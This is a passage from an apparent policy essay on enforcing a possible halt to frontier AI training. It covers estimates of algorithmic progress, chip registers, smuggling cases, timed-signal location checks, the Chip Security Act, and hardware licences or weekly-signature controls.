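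The low figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which covered only pre-training between 2012 and 2023. The high one comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, a MIRI colleague of Barnett's. For each level of a benchmark index, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and measured how quickly the compute required fell. The results ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold and an average, weighted by his own judgement, of nearly 60-fold. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lies between 2-fold and 200-fold. One critic, replying online, took the wide spread as proof that the method was unreliable, but still forecast that the compute required for one level of the index would fall about 13-fold over the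 next year.

Other estimates fall between these. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on a single scale and estimates about 6-fold with its main method. Ho reviewed the field in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). His best guess is 10-fold, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 50-fold, and he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the organisation's work, listed no newer estimate of the rate as of mid-September 2026.

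| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | A 100-fold margin lasts | A 10-fold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, pre-training only | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 20-fold | Scher's overall estimate | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |
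| 60-fold | Scher's weighted average | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |

Two years is a more reasonable central estimate for a 100-fold margin than either extreme, though Ho's range implies anywhere from 1.2 to 6.6 years. The margin is even less certain than the rate, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need.

These rates may also overstate how quickly a threshold would weaken once a restriction was in force. Scher measures catch-up, or how soon others can match a capability that someone has already achieved. Catching up is easier than being first, partly because developers can train small models on the output of larger ones. Under a ban, nobody would be training larger models to learn from. But while a government is on standby, developers can still train larger models, so the margin shrinks at the full rate until a ban begins.

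Algorithmic progress may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that two innovations that save more compute in larger training runs could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. If so, part of the measured progress came from growing compute budgets, and a cap on training would slow it. Small hidden clusters would also benefit less from these innovations than large data centres. But Gundlach and colleagues used at most 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in their experiments and extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. Ho thinks better data also explain much of the progress, and developers could keep improving data under a cap.

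For this reason, Barnett expects any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research too. He thinks officials could interview researchers about their work, since few people can now advance the frontier. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, limits on human researchers would achieve far less.

A frontier developer may be the first to build a dangerous model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 5-fold a year and that efficiency improves 2-fold to 6-fold. Together, these increase effective compute 10-fold to 30-fold each year. At that rate, a model that would need 100 times the compute of today's largest run, at today's efficiency, could be within a frontier developer's reach in 1.4 to 2 years. The developer would probably be a known company using a large data centre,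 so a government could order it to stop. If the government missed that chance, it would have to control a finished model, which is much harder.

### Objections to the idea of a closing window

Some critics doubt that chips will remain a useful point of control, whatever enforcement capacity governments build. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that smuggling and more efficient algorithms have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. It cites DeepSeek, which released a competitive model despite American export controls, and predicts that people will get around any single point of control.

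The comment is about one country's attempt to hold back a rival, which is harder than enforcing a restriction that both countries want and help to verify. It also acknowledges that export controls have limited Chinese companies' compute. It proposes combining compute thresholds with controls on inference and cloud access. This is an argument against relying on chip controls alone, and Barnett's plan already partly addresses it by adding research restrictions.

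*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Milton Mueller's position as the strongest sceptical view in the literature. He regards AI compute as ordinary distributed computing, so he thinks governing it would require total control over computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. The paper itself allows that, if distributed training continues to scale, outsiders could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training runs.

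Barnett concedes that nobody can identify a clear point of no return, such as how many untracked chips would be too many, and takes this as a reason to act early. But without a date, neither sceptics nor advocates can show whether that point is still far off or has already passed.

A short window also weakens the case for building the capacity at all. If there is an even chance that the capacity would stop working before a real danger appeared, it is worth no more than in the earlier example, where a government had an even chance of acting in time. An advocate whose argument relies on 60-fold annual progress therefore has to show that within about a year the capacity would be ready and a government would use it.

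### Which capacity to build first

Barnett recommends tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, developing monitoring devices, following what AI models can do, and holding talks between governments, especially those of the United States and China. He presents these measures as relatively inexpensive now. His reasoning suggests starting with those that become harder later.

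By that test, tracking new chips should come first. If the world's stock of compute keeps growing at Epoch AI's estimated rate of 3.3-fold a year, chips made in the next year will provide about 70 per cent of the total by the end of that year. A government that starts now would soon have records of most of the world's compute, if the main chip-making countries cooperate. If it waits a year, the untracked stock will be more than three times as large. Older chips still matter, because better algorithms will let a developer do more with them, but the search for them can wait until the untracked stock has stopped growing.

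Governments need to start monitoring AI capabilities at about the same time, because a chip register cannot show when a developer is close to training a dangerous model. Restriction is relatively easy only until that point, so the legal power to stop a training run has to be in place by then too. Drafting that power takes less time than building a register. Officials would also need authority to lower the compute threshold at which it applies, because a threshold fixed in law would become less useful as algorithms improved.

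Devices that distinguish training from inference can come later, because a government without them could still switch off whole data centres. The devices would mainly make a restriction less disruptive. Diplomacy shouldn't wait, because a chip register in one country cannot reveal training in another. This holds even though Barnett rates a refusal to accept verification as reversible.

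## Registering AI chips and their owners

If tracking new chips comes first, a government has to start with a chip register. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes one, called a "chip owner directory", as part of a plan to enforce rules on large training runs. Inspectors would pick some of an owner's chips at random and read their logs for signs of forbidden training. They would need the register because an owner could otherwise defeat the plan by training on chips the inspectors did not know about.

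### From factory to scrapyard

Shavit would start counting chips at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips fine enough for efficient training. Officials could film the key machines in these plants continuously. Each plant sends its wafers (silicon discs that hold many chips) to other firms, which cut them up and package the chips. Those firms are less concentrated, so Shavit wants secure transport at each step and would make the latest holder responsible for anything that goes missing. When a chip reaches its final owner, the directory links its unique number to that owner.

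Later designs add detail. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose recording each chip's serial number, past owners, place of use, declared purpose and every transfer between organisations or across borders. *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* proposes that a non-profit run the register and that the buyer confirm each transfer. Otherwise a seller could give chips to a smuggler and report a sale to a respectable company. Confirmation does not help if the reported buyer is working with the smuggler.

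The table combines these designs. Shavit asks only for updates when owners resell or damage chips, so the rows on repair and scrapping are an interpretation of what that would involve.

| Event | Who reports | What the register records | What counts as a discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip maker | Unique number and model | More chips leave the plant than the maker registers |
| Packaging | Packaging firm | Receipt and onward shipment | Chips disappear between two firms |
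| First sale | Seller and buyer | Owner and declared purpose | The buyer does not confirm |
| Installation | Data-centre operator | Site and operator | Chips stay uninstalled for months, or the site's power use does not match its chips |
| Resale | Seller and buyer | New owner and place | The chip turns up with someone else |
| Repair | Owner and repairer | Numbers of the faulty chip and its replacement | The faulty chip never reaches the repairer |
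| Scrapping | Owner and scrap firm | Date and proof of destruction | The owner cannot show the remains |

To check the register, an inspector picks a serial number and asks to see that chip. If the owner can produce it, the owner has not secretly sold it. Suppose a share *m* of an owner's listed chips has gone. A check of *s* randomly chosen chips then finds at least one missing with probability

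1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*s*</sup>

If 1 per cent of the listed chips are missing, 230 random checks give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 0.1 per cent are missing, the same chance requires about 2,300 checks. Timed-signal location checks could replace some visits, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining them with a central register. But checking listed chips cannot reveal a chip that was never listed, which is why the count at the factory is so important.

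Most discrepancies will be innocent. In a register of 20 million chips, an error in one record per thousand would create 20,000 false alarms. Officials would need to look first for large groups of missing chips with the same owner, since a few chips cannot train a frontier model.

### Chips or clusters

A government could instead register only large clusters. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The interim threshold was 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second in one data centre, or about 100,000 H100s at Shavit's figure of 10<sup>15</sup> per chip.

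In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, proposed quarterly reports. In its comments on the proposal, the Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, asked for a register of every large aggregation of advanced chips in the country. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on 20 January 2025, before BIS finalized the rule. A register meant to last for decades therefore needs a statute, which a president cannot revoke by order.

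Other rules and proposals use much lower thresholds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests registering data centres that draw more than one megawatt. An American export rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

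| Rule or proposal | What the threshold applies to | Size in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Reporting a cluster | About 100,000 |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Registering a data centre | About 1,000 |
| US export rule of November 2026 | Licence to supply a data centre that serves certain foreign companies | About 750 |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Keeping chips outside a monitored site | 16 |

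The 2023 threshold was high enough to miss important developers. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on a cluster of 50,000 Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. An American company with the same cluster would not have had to report it.

A register of large clusters is cheap to run because there are few of them, and it shows where a large training run could take place. But it does not track chips moving between owners, and a company can avoid registering by staying just below the threshold. A register of individual chips costs more but records each transfer. It also makes a restriction easier to tighten later. If better algorithms force a government to lower its threshold from 100,000 chips to 1,000, officials with a chip register already have the data they would otherwise need to collect.

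*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes registering chips and data centres, including data centres that could house AI chips but have none yet. It rates each register as feasible in less than a year. Officials could compare the two registers to spot sites that use a great deal of electricity but list few chips.

### Records that exist today

In the United States, BIS pieces together the movements of exported chips from trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, voluntary disclosures and some checks abroad, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

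American authorities began investigating the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed in 2024 over possible export violations, but didn't ask Nvidia for its sales records on the company until May 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). With a register of chips and their owners, an official could have looked up the sales when the investigation began.

The November 2026 rule goes some way towards a register. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS now expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients with American headquarters if the shipments are reported. Law firms differ on who must report them.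 Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the recipients must do so monthly, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the duty falls on the exporter or whoever transfers the chips. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

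A government could roughly check its register's totals against Epoch AI's estimates of who owns the world's AI chips, which draw on analysts' research, company statements and financial disclosures. But the estimates leave many owners unnamed and contain no serial numbers, so they cannot show that a particular chip has moved.

### How chips escape the records

*Covert Compute* (C4ADS, 2026), published in September by an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traces three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. C4ADS gets most of its funding from the US government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. But its main evidence is Chinese procurement records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings, which others can check. The three routes get around export controls, but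 each could also defeat a chip register.

The first route is direct purchase. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Small companies without credentials supplied the chips as part of much larger contracts. A register that listed every chip separately would make them harder to hide in a large order, but only if the last registered owner reported the sale.

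C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Chipmakers often send chips abroad for testing, so a shipment from Taiwan to Vietnam can look normal. Register officials could ask the testing plant to confirm that the chips had arrived and set a date for their return.

These two routes account for about $15 million of chips. The third, hidden ownership, may involve far more. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Tom's Hardware treats all of this hardware as having gone to China, but C4ADS reports only that Megaspeed imported it.

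A Chinese gaming company, 7Road Holdings, once owned Megaspeed. During a change of ownership in 2023, a Chinese businesswoman, Huang Le, briefly became the main shareholder. Swiftdata, a Singapore company, then bought Megaspeed. Thairath Online, relaying Bloomberg, describes Swiftdata as a shell company belonging to Tan Yong Pong, now Megaspeed's chief executive. Four days after the sale, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner. Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, about one eight-hundredth of the value of its imports through 2025.

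C4ADS considers Megaspeed's ultimate ownership unresolved and suspects that Huang Le still has influence there. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026.

Megaspeed's chip count is as troubling as its ownership. Bloomberg reported, as quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at its sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, as many as DeepSeek used for R1. If the gap is real, an inspector who asked to see five randomly chosen chips would have had a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But some chips may have been in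 storage. The Office of Senator Cotton wrote in a letter that American officials found chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre.

### Which owner to record

A register could list only the legal owner, whose name is on the invoice. This is simple, and officials can check it against company records. The register could also list the beneficial owner, meaning whoever ultimately controls the company or profits from it.

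A register of legal owners can mislead even when every entry is correct. Aivres, a Californian company, changed its name from Inspur after the US blacklisted affiliates of its Chinese parent in 2023. It then exported at least $5.6 billion of chips to Southeast Asia, according to CBS News reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*. Such a register would have listed Aivres as an American buyer. An owner could also divide chips among several companies to keep each below a registration threshold.

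Beneficial ownership is harder to track because a company can change hands without any chip moving. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, finds that thorough customer checks can reveal hidden owners before a sale but do not work as continuous monitoring. A register would therefore need a new declaration whenever control of a company changed.

To halt training, officials also need the name of the operator, who runs the data centre and can switch the chips off. Within their own country, they could often act knowing only the operator and the legal owner. They need to know the beneficial owner mainly to detect evasion, so a government short of time could record operators and legal owners first, then add beneficial owners, starting with the largest holdings.

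### How many chips are missing

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. She doesn't name the source, but the nearest published chip count is Epoch AI's 466,000. Epoch AI compares its figure with earlier estimates from the newsletter ChinaTalk and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

| Estimate | Period | Chips smuggled | 90 per cent range |
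|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1.0 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.1 million |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's number and Epoch AI borrowed part of its model. Epoch AI also had to guess how much smuggling is discovered, and settled on about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, Megaspeed and an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in its list of alleged diversions, and courts have yet to test most of the allegations.

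The 466,000 chips would be enough for 4 to 46 frontier training runs, at 10,000 to 100,000 chips each. No single buyer is likely to hold them all. Chinese dealers told reporters of orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time, and one described an order for 2,000. Large diversions are a greater threat to a halt because they could put enough chips for a frontier run in one place.

A register would have to be very complete to rule out a hidden run. Epoch AI also converts its estimate into H100-equivalents, because newer chips are more powerful, and gets 660,000, about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute. That implies a world total of a little over 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A register that covered 99 per cent of them would still miss more than 200,000, enough for two of the largest runs if someone gathered them.

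### Chips sold before registration

Shavit expected that chips sold before registration would matter less as newer chips became more powerful. But the old chips remain usable until they wear out or their owners scrap them, and Shavit notes that this unmonitored compute limits how small a training run the system can reliably detect.

The largest owners are the easiest place to start. Declarations from the five biggest would cover about 71 per cent of the existing stock, leaving roughly 6 million H100-equivalents with everyone else. The *ohgood* proposal recommends starting with whatever identifiers current chips have instead of waiting for better ones.

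Owners of smuggled chips will declare them only if it is safe to do so, and a declaration is evidence of an export-control offence. But each declared chip is one less to search for during a halt, so a government that wants standby capacity may have to offer an amnesty. This would reward past smuggling and could encourage more of it before the deadline.

### National or international

A single country can start sooner. *Report evaluating an AI chip registration policy* proposes that Congress direct BIS to register high-end chips and record their transfers. Under the proposal, Congress might also extend American rules on foreign-made products so that BIS could track owners abroad. This would use an existing agency and the influence the United States has through its chip designers.

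Shavit argues that no single government can monitor the international supply chain and proposes that a group of governments do it on behalf of all. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. China would have little reason to trust an American register, or to help complete it. Epoch AI notes that selling smuggled chips is not illegal within China, so an American agency that lost track of chips there would have nobody to ask about them. If both countries wanted a halt, China could register the chips on its territory itself, including smuggled ones.

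A national register is enough to enforce a domestic restriction. It is also a useful start towards enforcing a wider restriction if it records chips in a form that an international body could later adopt.

### Privacy, secrecy and control

Owners may object that a register exposes their private affairs. Shavit considers policing home computers ethically unacceptable, so would exempt personal devices and the small fraction of data-centre chips that individuals buy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests limiting registration to certain chips or volumes. The proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips, and the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, defends it by saying that Nvidia already collects more invasive data about its customers. This reply is incomplete because a government, unlike Nvidia, can use information to fine or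 shut down a company.

Commercial secrecy is a stronger concern for large companies. A full register would reveal how fast each developer was expanding, and a list of sites could help thieves or saboteurs. Sealing the records would protect this information, but opening them would let outsiders find errors that officials had missed. Journalists, for example, traced restricted Nvidia equipment in Shanghai partly through loan documents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China*. One compromise is to publish national totals, keep sites and serial numbers sealed, and let accredited auditors compare the sealed records with outside evidence. Buyers could also check whether a particular chip was missing without seeing who owned the others.

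Another objection is that a chip's location reveals little about who uses it. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with Chinese ties. Renting makes this a practical problem. Reuters found 26 records of Chinese universities buying or renting restricted computing power from domestic suppliers, according to Cybernews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. A register can lead an inspector to the operator, but the inspector then needs the operator's customer records to find out who is using the chips.

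Some critics worry more about what officials might do with the data than about the data itself. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that some ways of verifying how owners use their chips could give a regulator far-reaching control over them, but adds that careful design can limit those powers. The law could list the purposes for which officials may search a register and require a record of every search, so that a court could later see who searched it and why.

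## Locating chips and fitting controls that can limit them

A chip register lists where each chip should be, and location verification tests whether the chip is there. Officials can use timed signals over the internet to test thousands of chips without visiting them. To stop a chip from running without visiting it, a government would also need a control inside the chip, which the manufacturer would have to fit years before anyone knew whether a government would use it.

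### Timing a signal

Timed checks work because no signal can travel faster than light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the basic method. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, typically an unpredictable random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number proves that the chip signed the reply after receiving the challenge. The server then measures how long the exchange took.

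Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the exchange takes *t* milliseconds, the signal had at most half that time for each direction, so the chip's distance from the server is at most

200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t* km

A 10-millisecond round trip over fibre puts the chip within 1,000 km. The chip is usually much closer, because cables bend and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Each extra tenth of a millisecond adds 10 km to the radius. Radio links are faster than fibre, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious inspector would allow for 1,500 km.

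The reply time required depends on what officials want to know. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds. The nearest part of China is nearly 2,000 km away, too far for a reply that fast, so the chip is not in China, but it could be in Malaysia or Indonesia. A landmark in Hanoi, only about 150 km from the Chinese border, would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule China out. Each reply time places the chip within a circle around the landmark, so using several landmarks narrows the area to where the circles overlap. IAPS cites research with a median error of under 100 km and notes that accuracy depends on how close together the servers are.

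Timed signals can locate a chip precisely enough for most export controls, which restrict chips by country. Enforcing a halt is harder because officials need to know which building a chip is in. To distinguish two data centres 20 km apart, a server would need to receive the chip's reply within 0.2 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it. The signals could show that a cluster had not left the region, but an inspector would have to confirm that it was still in the declared building.

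A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one could be caused by either distance or a congested network. Tech Policy Press objects that owners can easily route location signals through proxies, computers that pass messages on. This is a serious problem for methods that rely on an internet address, but less so for timed signals, because a detour adds delay and makes the chip look farther away. For the same reason, IAPS considers timed signals harder to fake than GPS, although GPS is more precise.

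### What a timed signal cannot show

Avellar notes that timed checks reveal little while chips are being shipped or stored, because a chip that is switched off cannot reply. The boxed chips that American officials found at a Malaysian data centre would not have replied, and neither would chips on their way to a smuggler. Some data centres also keep their machines off the internet for security, and CAIS Action Fund suggests in-person audits for these sites.

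The reply also doesn't show what the chip is doing. A cluster training a forbidden model can answer every challenge on time, just as one serving customers can. During a halt, officials would use location checks to decide where to send inspectors, who would then have to find out whether training had stopped.

Finally, the check identifies a key, so it is only as reliable as the chip's protection of that key. Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access might extract the key, which would let another device answer in the chip's place. Their paper, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, proposes recognising each chip by tiny differences in its hardware. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

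### Comparing the methods

In 2026, CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published the most detailed comparison of location methods. It covers five categories: in-person inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, timed signals, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to.

They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only in-person inspections and timed signals met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Video, for example, is not secure because an owner can stage what the camera sees, as Avellar points out. Network data can reveal little about a chip's physical location. The Israeli security firm Lava recently identified 32 restricted Nvidia chips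 in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, but could not tell where they were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each of the two qualifying methods would detect for a given cost. In-person inspections did not beat timed signals in any scenario. An earlier IAPS estimate helps explain why. It put the cost of setting up a software-based timing system and running it for several years at under $1 million. Software can also check each additional chip at almost no extra cost, while an inspector has to travel to each site.

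CSET nevertheless concludes that the best approach would probably combine timed signals with a small number of inspections. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and has secretly sold 100 of them. Inspectors choosing chips at random would need about 2,300 checks for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If 98,000 chips respond to a timed signal and 2,000 do not, mostly because of faults or maintenance, inspectors can check only those 2,000. If all the missing chips are in that group, they make up 5 per cent of it, and about 45 checks give the same chance. This reduction depends on the chips' keys being secure, because a missing chip would not be in that group if its key were used to respond from the right place.

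CSET designed its comparison for export controls, where finding some diverted chips is a success. Feldgoise describes the aim as generating leads and making smuggling more expensive, and he thinks nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter. A halt would require more complete detection, since a single undetected cluster might be enough for a dangerous training run. The study is good evidence that timed signals are worth installing, but it does not show that they would find enough chips to enforce a halt.

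### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, an American bill, is the closest any legislature has come to requiring location checks. Its sponsors want to stop smugglers from diverting legally exported chips to China, not to halt AI development. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, back it in the House.

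The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the revised text and compares it with the original. Rehman has no legal training, but the comparison is easy to follow.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
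| Exporters must report suspected diversion or tampering | Rule due within 180 days | Rule due within one year |
| Commerce Department must assess stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce Department and those stronger mechanisms | Must require them if appropriate | May require them, within two years of the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026 on these terms, basic mechanisms would be due by December 2027, and stronger ones might not be required until December 2030. These are the latest dates, so the department could move faster.

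The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. The options include timed signals, facility inspections and statements by the companies themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The choice matters because a company's own statement would fail CSET's security test. Rehman adds that the text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice, which could give an owner time to move chips back before the auditors arrive.

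In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, however, told MIT Technology Review in November that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. His account alone is weak evidence, because he wants the bill to pass and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

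Working software provides better evidence. A small team of generalist engineers built a prototype for Nvidia's H100 chip in a few weeks, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*. In late 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own system, an optional update that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with the company's servers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that its Fleet Intelligence software could show which country a chip was in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

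On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free. *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) explains that it runs on the customer's servers, reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia. On the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or exactly how it will verify locations during government audits.

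So the industry's claim that tracking may be infeasible is hard to sustain, but calling it "untested" is still partly right. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips. Nvidia says tens of millions are in use in approved countries, so that is about 0.5 per cent at most. Nobody has yet shown how well such a system works across a whole fleet when some owners are trying to defeat it.

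The bill's supporters have attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported that the Senate's version already contained the measure in November, although the White House had not endorsed it. Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, approved the measure on 3 December and was the last of the lawmakers whose approval it needed. Eastland, who covered the negotiations for Bloomberg, expected congressional leaders to release the final package within days. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed it.

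Even if it passes, the Act would give a government only part of what it needs for a halt. It applies only to exported chips, so it leaves out the American data centres where many frontier developers train their models. It allows, but does not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. The Act also provides no way to stop a chip. Nvidia has said that it wants no "kill switches" in its products, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill forbids them, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring them. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify an operating licence before connecting.

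### Operating licences

Operating licences make a chip stop or slow down unless an authority keeps renewing its permission to run, as the offline licences in the Compute Pause Button do. The Center for a New American Security proposed such licences in 2024, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. In a typical design, the manufacturer stores a licensing authority's public key in each chip. The chip can use this key to check the authority's signature on a licence but not to forge it.

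Withholding licence renewals is a more robust way to halt chips than sending a command to stop, which an owner could block by unplugging the network cable. A disconnected chip would still stop when its licence expired. The length of the licence determines how quickly a halt takes effect. Some chips could run for up to seven more days with weekly licences, and for up to a month with monthly ones.

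The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) points out that similar hardware mechanisms are already in use. iPhones use them to block unauthorised applications, and Google uses them to check remotely whether chips in its data centres have been compromised. But a phone's owner usually benefits from its security, whereas the owner of a licensed AI chip may stand to gain millions of dollars by defeating its controls. CNAS accepts that existing mechanisms would need hardening against sophisticated attacks.

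Besides licences, rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* considers bandwidth limits, which slow the connections between chips, and fixed sets, which allow a chip to work closely only with a predetermined group of others. Both make it harder to combine many chips for a large training run but still let small groups serve customers, so they would suit a halt that leaves existing services running. However, methods such as DiLoCo already allow groups of chips to train together with far less communication, and the limits would become less effective as these methods improved.

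### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes a blunter control in *d/acc* (2025). Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets the hardware keep running only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one would have no military affiliation. If any of them refused to sign, all the hardware would stop.

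Every device would use the same three signatures, so nobody could authorise one device without authorising all of them. Buterin chose this design because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and ordinary laws tend to exempt them. A government ordering a shutdown by law could quietly spare its own data centres, but a hardware control would make exemptions difficult. He would leave out consumer devices, and thinks the nuisance of going online each week would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to them.

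His aim is to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years at a critical time. He would support this only if he became convinced that liability rules, which make companies pay for the harm they cause, were not enough. He calls it a stopgap because he expects laptops to be able to do whatever supercomputers could do five years earlier.

How much a stop could cut compute depends on how many chips contain the control. Chips already in use do not have it, and adding tamper-resistant hardware to them would be difficult. If total compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and every new chip has the control from a certain day, a stop could cut compute by 90 per cent about 1.9 years after that day, and by 99 per cent after about 3.9 years. Manufacturers would first need time to design and test the control, so a government that wants this option in 2030 has to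 start well before then.

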